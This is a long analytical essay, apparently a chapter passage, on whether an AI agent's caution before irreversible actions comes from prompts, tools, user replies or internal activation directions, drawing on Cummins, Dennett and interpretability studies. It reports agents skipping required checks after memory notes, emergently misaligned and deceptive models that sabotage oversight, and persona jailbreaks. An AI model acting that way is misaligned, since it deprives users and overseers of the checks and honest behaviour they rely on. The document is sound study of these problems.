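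An agent has a trait only if it has the relevant dispositions. Engineers might show by the same method that the agent represents whether an action is reversible, and that this representation affects what it does. They would have found an internal cause of some of its behavior, but not necessarily caution. A reckless driver may know that the road is icy and use that knowledge to choose a more exciting route. To find out whether the agent is cautious, the engineers would still have to observe what it does when it represents an action as irreversible, and whether it does the same with payments and emails as with customer tables.

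## How to tell what keeps a trait in place when no single part does

A chess programmer once criticized a rival's program to Dennett by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because opponents could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But although the program represented many other things explicitly, it had no explicit representation of anything like "I should get my queen out early."

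Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, starts from this story and asks what about the program could make the remark true. He agrees with Dennett that such descriptions are common and useful, but objects that Dennett doesn't ask how they relate to what the system represents. "Inexplicit information" is his term for information a system has without representing it in any internal symbol, and he finds several kinds. The remark can be true of programs that work quite differently, and each would stop bringing the queen out under different conditions.

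### Four ways to bring out a queen

A chess program can adopt the goal of deploying its queen while it runs, even if that goal appears nowhere in its code. Suppose the program has a rule for adopting, in certain circumstances, the goal of deploying whichever piece currently has the highest rating. These circumstances usually arise early in the game, when that piece is the queen. Cummins calls this case boring because the program still has an explicit goal, which is roughly what Fodor demanded.

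Information can also lie in the order of a program's steps. Cummins describes a circuit fault-finding program that checks the capacitors only after verifying the power supply. Whenever it is checking capacitors, it has the information that the power supply works, though its memory doesn't store it. He calls such information control-implicit. Suppose a chess programmer tries to keep the queen at home by having the program consider the least valuable pieces first, and the queen only if no other move scores well enough. If the scoring favors aggressive moves, few early moves by lesser pieces will score well enough, and the program will turn to the queen far too soon.

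Cummins also describes domain-implicit information, part of which the environment supplies. The directions "Two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon" can lead someone to his house without stating where it is, and nobody can work out the location without following them on the streets or on a map. Similarly, a chess program might use poor tactics for controlling the center of the board. Good opponents exploit these tactics until only the queen can protect the program's knights. Cummins says that getting the queen out early is then the opponent's goal, so the programmer's remark is misleading, though the poor tactics still belong to the program.

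Finally, the code may contain the instruction to deploy the queen if it is early in the game. The program carries out this instruction without representing it, just as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it without representing a rule about stretching.

These four programs might play similarly against good opponents, but a tester could tell them apart by changing one thing at a time. The program with poor tactics would keep its queen at home against a weak opponent. The program that considers the queen last would keep it at home if aggression had less weight. The program that sets its own goal would bring out a rook if the rook had the highest rating. The program with the explicit instruction would bring out its queen in every case.

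### Whether an executed rule is a belief

Cummins denies that a program carrying out this instruction believes it should deploy its queen early, and he attributes that belief to the programmer. The program represents the positions of the pieces, and it can use these representations as premises in its reasoning and, if it can learn, revise them in light of evidence. It can do neither with the instruction, because it doesn't represent the instruction. A file on the computer may contain the instruction, but the software that runs the chess program reads that file, and the chess program doesn't.

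Cummins thinks executed rules provide the basic explanations in cognitive science, because what a system knows can affect its behavior only through the rules it executes. He also predicts that a system that infers what to do from what it knows will work at a different speed and make different errors than one that directly executes a rule for what to do. For example, a novice whose toaster won't start remembers that unplugged appliances don't work and infers that the plug needs checking, while an expert just checks the plug.

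This prediction helps the interpretivist, because if a belief has to serve as a premise and respond to evidence, an observer can look for both in behavior. A player who believed in bringing the queen out early would choose openings that free the queen, and would probably reconsider after losing the queen in twenty games. If the program does neither, "it thinks it should get its queen out early" leads to many wrong predictions, and "it tends to get its queen out early" is a better description. If it does both, an interpretivist will say it has the belief, however the code is written. The interpretivist can therefore agree with Cummins about this program without requiring a stored sentence.

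Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, proposes another answer on Dennett's behalf, treating the queen case as one of tacit desire. On his account, the program wants its queen out early because getting it out is a function of its behavior, just as we say that a fungus strangles a roundworm because it wants to eat the worm. This works if somebody designed the program to bring out the queen. But it fits badly with Cummins's example of the order of steps, to which Chandler applies it, because there the programmer was trying to keep the queen from coming out early.

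Whether the agent is cautious doesn't depend on which account of belief is right. A trait has no content that must serve as a premise, so the agent can be cautious even if it carries out a rule it never represents.

### What could keep the agent asking

Cummins wrote about chess programs and expert systems. He didn't extend his cases to language models, but the extension is natural because much of what determines an agent's behavior lies outside the network. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes an agent as a model plus a "harness" of instructions and guardrails, the tools it can use, and the environment where it runs.

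A single internal variable that detects when an action is irreversible and triggers a question would resemble the explicit goal in the boring case. Many small learned tendencies would resemble the executed instruction, because the agent would act on them without being able to consult them. The system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions at the start of its input, is explicit information by Cummins's standard, since the model can quote it and reason from it. A tool that blocks unapproved deletions works like the order of steps in the circuit program, because a completed deletion means that somebody approved it, even if the agent has no record of the approval. Users who welcome questions correspond to the good opponents.

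| What keeps the agent asking | Change that would end it | Cheap behavioral test |
|---|---|---|
| One internal variable | Further training, or direct interference with the network, shifts the variable | Show the agent a few examples of deleting without asking, and see whether it also asks less before payments and emails |
| Many small learned tendencies | Requests lack the familiar cues, or further training weakens the tendencies | Reword an irreversible request to remove one cue at a time, and see whether the asking fades gradually |
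| The system prompt | Someone edits or drops the line about confirmation | Repeat the same requests without the line |
| A tool that forces approval | Someone changes a setting or gives the agent a different tool | Give the agent a copy of the tool without the approval step, on test data |
| How users usually reply | Users begin to wave questions through or tell the agent to stop asking | Put a few such replies into the agent's history, then make a high-stakes request |

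Behavior is only weak evidence of whether an agent has one internal variable or many small tendencies. If examples about deletions also reduce questions about payments, the agent may have a single variable for irreversibility, or it may have taken the examples as a general instruction. An agent with a single variable might also compute it from the cues, so it too could gradually ask less often. Engineers would have to look inside the network for stronger evidence.

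The tests for prompts, tools and replies are much clearer, and they need few requests when the effect is large. If removing a line from the prompt reduces the asking rate from 95 to 15 percent, twenty requests with the line and twenty without it will almost certainly reveal the drop, since the agent should ask about 19 times in the first set and 3 in the second. Reliably detecting a drop from 95 to 85 percent would take about 140 requests in each set.

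### Prompts and approval steps

For some models, there is good reason to suspect that the prompt keeps the trait in place. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers, warns that without guidance Claude Opus 4.6 might take actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting files or posting to external services. It offers a sample prompt that tells the model to consider how reversible an action is and to ask before risky ones. An agent with this prompt could produce a log much like the company's, and it might stop asking if that one paragraph were removed. Its caution might still extend to a web domain that nobody mentioned, because the sample states a general principle as well as examples, and a capable model could apply that principle to new cases.

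A prompt also leaves the decision to the model. The guide has separate instructions for agents that handle money, and Anthropic says these guide Claude but don't enforce anything. Anthropic therefore recommends that a person approve each use of any tool that can move money.

In some systems, the component that decides when to ask for a person's approval is separate from the one that proposes actions. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes human-in-the-loop agents with a separate "action guard" prompt, which is used to check, given the proposed action and recent history, whether the action needs human approval because it is irreversible or potentially harmful. Such a system can ask before sending an email even if the component that proposed the email has no tendency to ask.

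Approval steps can also disappear while the model stays the same. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before running commands or modifying files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that people got tired of this and stopped paying close attention to what they were approving. Anthropic later made auto mode the default on several subscription plans, as *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains. In auto mode, a classifier checks each action and tries to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Claude may still ask after a block, but logs from before and after the change could show very different numbers of confirmations from the same model.

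The tester should record whether the model or the software around it produced each question. If the software produced them all, the system as a whole asks before irreversible actions, but the log is no evidence that the model is cautious.

### How users reply

People's replies to an agent tend to change as they get used to it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* summarizes a study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted more often when something looked unusual.

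In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested how telling an agent to stop asking for confirmation can affect its later behavior when it keeps notes between sessions. They gave agents 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. The first time an agent asked for confirmation, the user answered with something like "you don't need to keep asking me." The agent finished the chore and wrote a note. In a new session with this note, it got one of 300 simulated tasks with much higher stakes. In 200 of them, a careful agent would find a reason to go back to the user before acting. In the other 100, it could find the problem by running a check itself.

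Without notes, the agents acted without the required check in fewer than 1 percent of episodes. With notes but no retraining, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66 to 81 percent, depending on the type of task, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35 to 58 percent. When the agents got the transcript of the earlier session instead of a note, the rates were between 10 and 60 percent.

All the chores involved coding, but the notes had about as much effect on everyday tasks. When a task called for checking with the user, Sonnet 4.6 failed to do so in 79 percent of everyday episodes and 81 percent of coding ones. The notes' wording is a simpler explanation for this than a single internal variable that controls caution in both areas. One note read that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions", and 93 percent of the notes were broader than what the user had said. An agent that follows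 such a general instruction will stop asking on every kind of task, whatever its internal structure.

Wording can't be the whole explanation, because transcripts also had an effect, and they record only what the user said. For Sonnet 4.6, transcripts did about as much harm as notes on tasks where the agent had to carry out a batch of already reviewed decisions. Liang and colleagues also found that a note's breadth didn't consistently predict how often the agent acted unsafely. A company should therefore read the notes and also test its agent with them loaded.

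The researchers designed these tasks to expose harmful effects, and most of the models came from one family, so the percentages don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use. The comparison with and without notes is still good evidence that these models' caution depends on what users have told them.

### Supports that overlap

Removing one support at a time can mislead a tester if the agent has more than one. Suppose an agent asks before 95 percent of deletions. It asks before 93 percent without the line in the prompt, 94 percent without the tool's approval step, and only 20 percent without both. Either support alone is enough to keep the rate high, but a tester who never removed both together could wrongly conclude that neither matters and that the caution must come from training.

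The tester can find this out by trying all eight combinations of the line present or absent, the approval step on or off, and the notes loaded or empty. Twenty requests in each combination make 160 runs. The results also partly answer the realist who doubted that the agent has a second route to its question, since such a route sometimes exists and a behavioral test can find it.

### Training as selection

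If something in the prompt or tools supports a trait, it is easy to test this by removing it. Learned tendencies are harder to isolate, but how the agent acquired them gives some evidence about when they will last.

As the example of birds' wings showed, selection can produce a regularity without an internal rule that describes it. Dennett thinks philosophers have tended to overlook such regularities, which fall between those due to physical laws, like the motion of planets, and those due to consulting a rule, like the actions of a person following a recipe. Selection preserves regularities that a good designer would have chosen, so a system that designs itself will tend to develop them.

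Training resembles selection, though it usually adjusts one network many times instead of choosing among many networks. Each adjustment makes rewarded responses more likely, and whatever produces those responses tends to stay, whatever form it takes. Anthropic says it places Claude in ambiguous situations during training and reinforces pausing instead of making assumptions. It also reports that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt only slightly more often. Anthropic offers this as a sign of what the training achieves, which may be right, but it gives no figures for a model without this training.

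If developers rewarded an agent for asking in many varied situations, we have some reason to expect it to keep asking in similar ones. If it relied at first on the word "delete", it would have failed in training scenarios that said "purge" or "overwrite", and further adjustments would have strengthened its response to other cues. Training of this kind tends to produce more than one route to the same behavior, so the asking should survive ordinary changes of wording. The weights also stay fixed after training until somebody changes them, so a model doesn't lose a tendency through disuse the way cave fish can lose their eyes over generations in the dark.

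New fine-tuning restarts the selection, possibly with different rewards. If the company trains its agent to write shorter replies and the examples include no irreversible actions, nothing in that training keeps the agent asking before it takes one.

Selection also gives no reason to expect one rule over another if both would have earned the same rewards. If someone was available to answer in every training scenario, then "ask before irreversible actions" and "ask before irreversible actions when someone is there" did equally well. Training could have produced either, but they lead to different behavior when the agent runs alone. A trait that is only a side effect is even less likely to persist. The chess program that considers its queen last brings it out only because of how it scores other moves, and a programmer who improved the scoring would end the habit without noticing it existed.

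Training may also do little to instill a behavior that the prompt already produces. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in all capital letters. Without further instructions in the training prompts, the model went on to answer unrelated questions in capitalized Spanish. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts and removed it afterward, the model answered in English, though still often in capitals. They suggest that the line made the Spanish less surprising, so there was less pressure to change the model as a whole.

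When a model learns from an example of a yes-or-no choice, standard training changes the log-odds of the example's answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that answer. Suppose an agent would ask for confirmation 20 percent of the time without a line about confirmation in its prompt, and 98 percent of the time with it. Training on an example of asking then pushes the agent toward asking in proportion to 0.8 without the line and 0.02 with it, so the push is forty times smaller when the line is present.

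A prompt may still bring out a trait that the model doesn't show by default. Tan and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code, which normally makes them give malicious answers on other topics too. Adding a line to the training prompts that called the model malicious and evil greatly reduced this effect, but prompting the trained models with "You write insecure code" could still bring the malicious answers back.

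They didn't test caution, so how it would respond to such training is a guess. But the Spanish example has nothing to do with harm, which suggests that the effect is fairly general. Suppose the company fine-tunes its agent on a thousand of its own logged episodes, with the line about confirmation in every prompt. The model may learn very little caution from these examples, even if they show it almost perfectly. Before shortening the prompt because the agent seems to have learned to ask, the company should run the same requests without the line.

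## How to read internal evidence for and against a dedicated realizer

If the agent still asks for confirmation after the company has changed its prompt, its tools and its users' replies, the cause is probably in the network, either as one variable or as many small learned tendencies. Researchers have looked for single variables behind sycophancy, refusal and other traits by reading and changing models' activations. Their studies don't cover asking before irreversible actions, so the company can use their methods but not their results.

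### Five conditions

A single internal state would count as the dedicated realizer of the agent's caution if it met five conditions:

1. It tracks the trait, so it is stronger when the agent is about to ask than when it isn't.
2. Strengthening it makes the agent ask more often.
3. Suppressing it stops the agent from asking.
4. Changing it does little else, and the agent still writes correct commands.
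5. All this holds across contexts, for payments and emails as well as deletions.

A state can meet one condition for being a dedicated realizer and fail another. It can track a trait without controlling it, just as a car's fuel gauge tracks the fuel in the tank but pushing the needle up doesn't add any. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) mentions a similar case, in which researchers found a direction in a model's activations that detected sycophancy but was not much use for changing it. A state can also be needed for a trait without being dedicated to it. Disconnecting a car's battery turns off the headlights, but it also stops the radio and the starter motor, so the battery isn't a dedicated headlight part.

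### Extracting a direction

At each layer, or stage of its computation, a model's activations form a list of numbers, often several thousand long. An activation direction is a fixed pattern of changes to those numbers. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, explain the method that Runjin Chen and colleagues used in *Persona Vectors* (2025). The researchers instruct a model to show a trait in one set of answers and to avoid it in another, average the activations over each set, and subtract:

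v = (average activation in answers with the trait) − (average activation in answers without it)

Suppose a layer had only three numbers, which averaged (3, 1, 4) in sycophantic answers and (1, 1, 5) in the others. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (2, 0, −1). To measure sycophancy in a new answer, we multiply each of its numbers by the matching number in the direction and add up the results. An answer with the numbers (2, 7, 1) scores 4 + 0 − 1 = 3. To steer the model, we add a multiple of the direction while the model is writing. Adding it twice gives (6, 7, −1), which scores 13. To suppress the direction completely, we subtract enough of it to bring the score to 0, which leaves (0.8, 7, 1.6).

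The subtraction picks up every difference between the two sets, including unintended ones. In the company's log, most requests that led to a question were irreversible and most of the others weren't, so comparing the two groups could easily yield a direction for the word "delete". It would be better to compare the 475 irreversible requests that led to a question with the 25 that didn't, or to run the same requests with the agent prompted to ask and prompted not to ask.

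Chen and colleagues demonstrated the method on traits such as sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). Zeng and colleagues applied it to 53 traits in two models with public weights, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, and had a language model score the answers from 0 to 100. Steering had its largest effects on traits the models don't normally show, such as hyperbole and sycophancy. Across 19 general traits, it raised scores by about 21 points on average in Qwen3-8B and 11 in gpt-oss-20b. But scores for nine traits related to work as an agent, such as "resourceful" and "collaborative", rose by less than 4 points on average.

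Those nine traits may still have corresponding directions. Both models already scored at least 70 on all of them, which left less room for an increase, and the experiment only strengthened directions, without suppressing any. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a similar ceiling for "dependable", and also that suppressing directions reduced the corresponding traits. If an agent already asks before 95 percent of irreversible actions, strengthening a direction can raise that rate by at most 5 points, so its engineers would learn more from suppressing the direction.

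### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that separates the assistant persona from other characters. They had three models with public weights answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as gamer and oracle, with five prompts per role. For each model, they took the average activation when it answered as the usual assistant and subtracted the average across the roles it fully played.

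Steering activations toward the assistant end made prompts that use a persona to obtain harmful answers less effective. Without steering, these prompts succeeded 65 to 89 percent of the time. Steering the other way made the models more likely to claim to be someone else. For example, when told to act as an economist, Qwen 3 32B claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering in this direction often produced a mystical, theatrical style.

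The researchers also tried a gentler intervention called activation capping. If an activation's score on the axis falls below a threshold, capping raises the score to that threshold. Otherwise, it leaves the activation alone. This reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 percent without lowering performance on four benchmarks of general ability. The researchers chose the settings using these same tests, so the result is probably somewhat optimistic.

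This is good evidence that the axis affects behavior, but it is a poor candidate for the dedicated realizer of any one trait. A model's position on the axis correlated at only 0.39 to 0.52 with how often the model then gave harmful answers, which accounts for about 15 to 27 percent of the variation. The axis measures how far a model is from its usual assistant persona, not which character has replaced it. Prompts to play an angel and a demon moved a model about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

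If the agent's caution is part of its assistant persona, suppressing this direction might stop the questions by disrupting the whole persona. The engineers would need to check whether the agent still behaved like an assistant in other respects.

In simulated conversations, Lu and colleagues could also predict much of the variation in a model's position on the axis from the user's last message alone. Models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code, and drifted away when users described emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. In Chalmers's terms, the position is an occurrent state, while a trait is a disposition. Engineers would have to look at the weights as well to find what makes a model return to its usual persona with each ordinary request.

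### The toxic persona

Tan and colleagues' models became malicious on other topics after training on insecure code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) looks for what such training changes inside GPT-4o. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent activations as combinations of a few features from a very large set. Each feature has its own direction in activation space.

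"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" started with 2.1 million features and selected 1,000, mainly by how much their activity increased after fine-tuning on bad advice. It then tested each one by steering the model with it, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective was a feature called the "toxic persona", which normally responds to passages quoting morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in this feature's activity also separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones in the comparison.

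The researchers selected features for their power to steer, so the selected features would be expected to steer well. It is more impressive that one feature tracked misalignment across many kinds of training data, including bad advice about health, law and car maintenance.

Even so, the toxic persona doesn't account for all misalignment. Strengthening it increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, which a feature for sarcasm and satire could produce. Models trained on different bad data also misbehaved in different ways, and no single feature reproduced all of any model's misbehavior. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, report a similar variety in four models with public weights. Fine-tuning strengthened features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related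 to safety and the assistant's identity. Steering individual features raised misalignment to as much as 62 percent in aligned models and lowered it to near-normal levels in misaligned ones. Several features can therefore each control much of the behavior called "misaligned".

### Sycophancy and refusal

If a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5, a sycophantic model might agree, call the user brilliant, or both. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these behaviors have the same internal cause. The researchers extracted separate directions for agreeing with a wrong claim, agreeing with a right one, and praising the user. In the main experiments, they used only questions that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally, so they wouldn't mistake ignorance for sycophancy.

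They compared the directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for right and wrong agreement had a cosine of about 0.99. This fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in later layers. The cosine between the praise direction and either agreement direction stayed below 0.2 throughout.

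Steering confirmed the separation between the behaviors. In Qwen3-30B, steering along the direction for wrong agreement changed that behavior by an average of 16.6 percentage points and each other behavior by no more than about 1 point on average. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, steering along the praise direction changed praise by 38.8 points and other behaviors by an average of up to 7.9 points. The separation was weaker but still present on harder questions about popular misconceptions.

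Chen and colleagues nevertheless steered sycophancy with a single direction. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a direction extracted from mixed examples overlaps with the direction for each behavior in the mixture. Suppose agreement has the direction (1, 0) and praise has (0, 1). Answers that show both will yield (1, 1), whose cosine with each is about 0.71. Adding this combined direction increases both behaviors, so a tester may wrongly conclude that they have one cause. The company's engineers could avoid this error by extracting one direction for asking before deletions and another for asking before payments, then checking whether each also changes the other behavior.

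An interpretivist can accept all this and still call models sycophantic. The word is useful if a model that agrees with wrong claims is also more likely to flatter. We can't learn whether that is true from the main experiments, because the researchers varied agreement and praise independently. A realist, however, has reason to replace "sycophantic" with narrower traits, since the direction for wrong agreement comes much closer to being a dedicated realizer than any direction for sycophancy in general.

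Refusal may have several realizers even though it looks like a single behavior. Earlier research suggested that one direction determines whether a model refuses a request. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead found families of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions in every model they tested. They also found separate directions that barely affected one another, and suppressing several together had a larger effect than suppressing one.

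Researchers warn that two directions at right angles in one layer can still interact later, because the network combines its activations in nonlinear ways. For a stricter test of independence, they suppressed one direction and measured how strongly the other appeared in every layer.

Several signals can each look like the dedicated realizer. Suppose a model refuses whenever three internal signals add up to more than 5, and each signal is at 2 for a harmful request. Removing any one leaves a total of 4, so the model no longer refuses. For a harmless request, all three are at 0, and raising any one to 6 makes the model refuse. Each signal therefore passes both the suppression and strengthening tests, and an engineer who found only one would probably stop looking for others.

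### The findings against the five conditions

| Candidate | Tracks the trait | Strengthening produces it | Suppressing removes it | Does little else | Holds across contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant Axis (Lu and colleagues) | Moderately, judging by later harmful answers | Yes | Yes, models adopt other identities more readily | No, it goes with many traits at once | Three models and several kinds of conversation |
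| Toxic persona (Wang and colleagues) | Yes, in the models compared | Yes | Yes, in fine-tuned models | Unclear | Many kinds of bad advice, mostly in one model |
| One direction for sycophancy (Chen and colleagues) | Useful for monitoring | Yes | Not tested by Zeng and colleagues | No, it can change agreement and praise together | Uncertain |
| Wrong agreement (Vennemeyer and colleagues) | Yes, from the middle layers on | Yes | Hard to tell, since models rarely agreed with wrong claims before steering | Mostly | Three models, with weaker results on harder questions |
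| Refusal directions (Wollschläger and colleagues) | Partly tested | Yes, with many directions | Yes, with many directions | Mostly, though truthfulness scores fell by 2 to 4 points | Three families of models |

The evidence is strongest for the strengthening condition, which is also the easiest to test, and weakest for the contexts condition. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took a direction for "evil" from descriptions of characters and tested it on three kinds of text. The direction raised scores by an average of 21.5 points in dialogue, 11.2 in descriptions and 6.7 in narration. The standard deviations ranged from about 23 to 31 points, so the effect on a single answer was very hard to predict.

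Other studies have found similar problems. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which steering worked on average but had no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on some inputs. Changing the prompt could also weaken the effect. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), directions for the Big Five were useful for detecting traits, but explicit personality instructions consistently overrode them, and models were hard to steer in some settings, such as customer service. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) warns that even monitoring is unreliable when the text differs much from the examples used to extract the direction.

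The most worrying result for an agent comes from *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which found that steering could change a model's rhetoric and strategy in different ways. A direction extracted from careful-sounding replies might make the company's agent write more about the risks of deletion without making it ask before deleting anything. The engineers should therefore judge a direction by the commands the agent runs.

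### Producing a trait and explaining it

Steering along a direction can make an agent ask questions, but that direction may not be what normally makes it ask. Strong steering can push activations to values they would hardly ever reach on their own. To show that the agent normally relies on the direction, engineers would have to find it active when the agent asks questions without steering, then suppress it and see the questions stop.

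Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that steering cannot single out one direction. Adding a small multiple α of a direction v to a model's activations changes its outputs by roughly αJv, where the matrix J gives the sensitivity of each output to each activation. If another vector w has no effect, so that Jw = 0, then J(v + w) = Jv, and steering with v + w has the same effect as steering with v. The same is true for any multiple of w, so infinitely many directions work equally well.

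A realist can reply to this argument that w has no effect, and that whatever v and v + w have in common could still be the dedicated realizer. J also depends on the prompt, so a vector that has no effect on the response to one request may affect the response to another.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also ran experiments in which they extracted directions for five traits in two models, using two methods. Some of the resulting pairs were more than 90 degrees apart, and one was about 123 degrees apart, yet the average effects of the two directions in each pair differed by at most slightly more than a quarter of a standard deviation. If both directions in a pair steer well, this is a real problem for the claim that one of them is the trait's internal cause. But two directions will also have similar effects if neither does much, and comparing them with each other can't rule that out.

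Failing to find a direction is also weak evidence that none exists. When Zeng and colleagues looked for an "evil" direction in gpt-oss-20b, the model refused to write the evil answers that the method needs. They then extracted a direction from a fine-tuned version of the model, and it worked in the original. Averaging can also hide a state. If one of the agent's internal numbers is 3 or −3 when the agent asks and 0 when it doesn't, both averages may be 0, and subtracting one from the other will then show no difference.

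A failed search is stronger evidence against a dedicated realizer when the method is more likely to find one that exists. Suppose the company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a dedicated realizer exists, and its method never reports one that isn't there. A failed search lowers that chance to about 9 percent if the method finds an existing realizer 90 percent of the time, but only to about 41 percent if it finds one 30 percent of the time. Nobody knows this success rate for a trait like caution, so the engineers who found no part for it have learned little about whether one exists.

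### Friedman and Duede: start with behavior

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that internal methods are too fragile to settle questions about models' minds without behavioral tests across many contexts. They criticize a common procedure in which researchers list the features of a belief, find an internal state that has them, and conclude that the model has beliefs. Their main objection is that the same internal evidence often fits another mental state just as well.

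Friedman and Duede's best example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of the trial without believing it. Both states can influence what she says, and both can apply to many topics, but a belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts, while acceptance changes with the practical stakes. A probe that classifies a statement as true from a model's activations can't by itself show which state the model is in. Someone has to change the stakes while keeping the evidence the same, and see what the model does. Friedman and Duede also mention a truth probe that researchers trained on affirmative statements, which failed on negative ones.

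The neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. They also discuss fish that sense their surroundings with an electric field. Researchers found the mechanism that filters signals from prey only after they had watched the fish hunt and learned which signals to test.

Friedman and Duede recommend severe tests, the philosopher Deborah Mayo's term for tests that a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. Suppose the company gives its agent ten irreversible requests that avoid the word "delete", and the agent passes if it asks before acting on at least eight. An agent that asks before 95 percent of irreversible actions will pass about 99 percent of the time. An agent that responds only to the word "delete", and otherwise asks 15 percent of the time, will pass less than once in 100,000 attempts. Friedman and Duede also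 suggest varying the model's training or standing instructions, its tools and the earlier conversation.

Their argument is even stronger for traits than for beliefs, since a trait is a tendency to behave in a certain way. The steering studies also relied on behavior, usually scored by another model, to interpret their directions. But this shows only that internal evidence can't replace behavioral tests. Friedman and Duede allow that internal work may produce important results, though they expect it to be the smaller part of the explanation.

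### What behavioral tests can miss

The best realist answer is that internal evidence can reveal a change before behavioral tests do. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different proportions of bad ones. With only 5 percent bad examples, the toxic persona feature was already more active, but the misalignment score was still 0. The test detected misalignment only when the proportion of bad examples reached 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code.

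The same feature was more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0 on the main misalignment test too, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

Suppose the log-odds that an agent deletes a table without asking are −8, or about 1 chance in 3,000, and further training raises them to −6, or about 1 in 400. A test with 100 requests will probably find no failures in either case. But if an internal direction reflects the log-odds, it will show the change clearly. If similar training raises the log-odds by another 4, to −2, the agent will delete the table without asking about 12 percent of the time.

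Friedman and Duede could reply that Wang and colleagues knew what the feature meant only because they had already seen misaligned models misbehave. Wang and colleagues partly address this by repeating their search for features that had become more active, using only the fine-tuning data and not the misalignment test. The toxic persona feature was still among the top 100. But they would have had to steer the model and observe its behavior to learn which of those features mattered. No one knows how often such a feature becomes more active without any misbehavior following, so a company that discarded every model in which it did might discard many harmless ones.

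The realist's answer therefore supports looking inside the model, but it doesn't show that a trait must have a dedicated realizer. A feature can be a useful early warning of a behavior even if it is one of ten features that contribute to it, as the toxic persona feature was.

### When to look inside

Looking inside a model requires access to its activations, which a company that rents the model over the internet usually doesn't have. With access, the search can take a modest amount of computation. Zeng and colleagues put a full search at around 10 hours on a graphics processor for each trait. The larger requirement is time from people who can tell a good candidate direction from one that represents the word "delete".

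If the company only wants to know how many confirmations to expect next month, it can use the log without looking at activations. It also doesn't need to look at activations if the questions stop when someone removes a line from the prompt, because it can protect that line.

Internal evidence becomes more useful when failures are rare and very harmful. The company needs about 1,200 test requests to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 400 requests, and about 9,000 for one that occurs once in 3,000. Each request should also be realistic enough that the agent doesn't treat it as a test. A direction that engineers have already checked against behavior could help them decide which requests to try first.

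Fine-tuning is a particularly good time to compare internal readings, because the company has to repeat its behavioral tests afterward anyway and engineers can run the same requests through the old and new versions. If a direction that was active before the agent's questions in the old version is much weaker in the new one, the company should test the new version on many more requests, even if the agent still asked before every deletion in a small test.

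## How to decide what a trait predicts under distribution shift

The company's log comes from office hours, but it wants to run its agent overnight, when nobody will be there to answer questions. To predict what the agent will do then, the company has to assume that whatever made the agent ask questions during the day will still be present at night, and that it will work the same way. Even a description that compresses the daytime log extremely well gives little support to either assumption, because somebody was on duty in every episode.

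### Ella's two interpreters

Dennett imagines two gamblers, Brown and Jones, who have predicted Ella's behavior equally well for years from different descriptions of her. When their bets differ, each wins some, and neither can use the results to improve his description. They now disagree about whether she will kill herself. Dennett concludes that one dramatic success for Brown need not show that his description was closer to the truth all along.

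Some descriptions can still be refuted. If Jones explains afterward that Ella mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates, he is inventing beliefs to save his account, which Dennett thinks we can reject.

Dennett also considers the realist objection that in the last seconds before Ella pulls the trigger, something in her is carrying out the decision, and anyone who looked closely enough would side with Brown. He agrees, and adds that enough detail might have revealed the outcome earlier. But he replies that an observer who examines such details has left the intentional stance for the design or physical stance. He also accepts that predictions from these lower stances override those from the intentional stance when they conflict.

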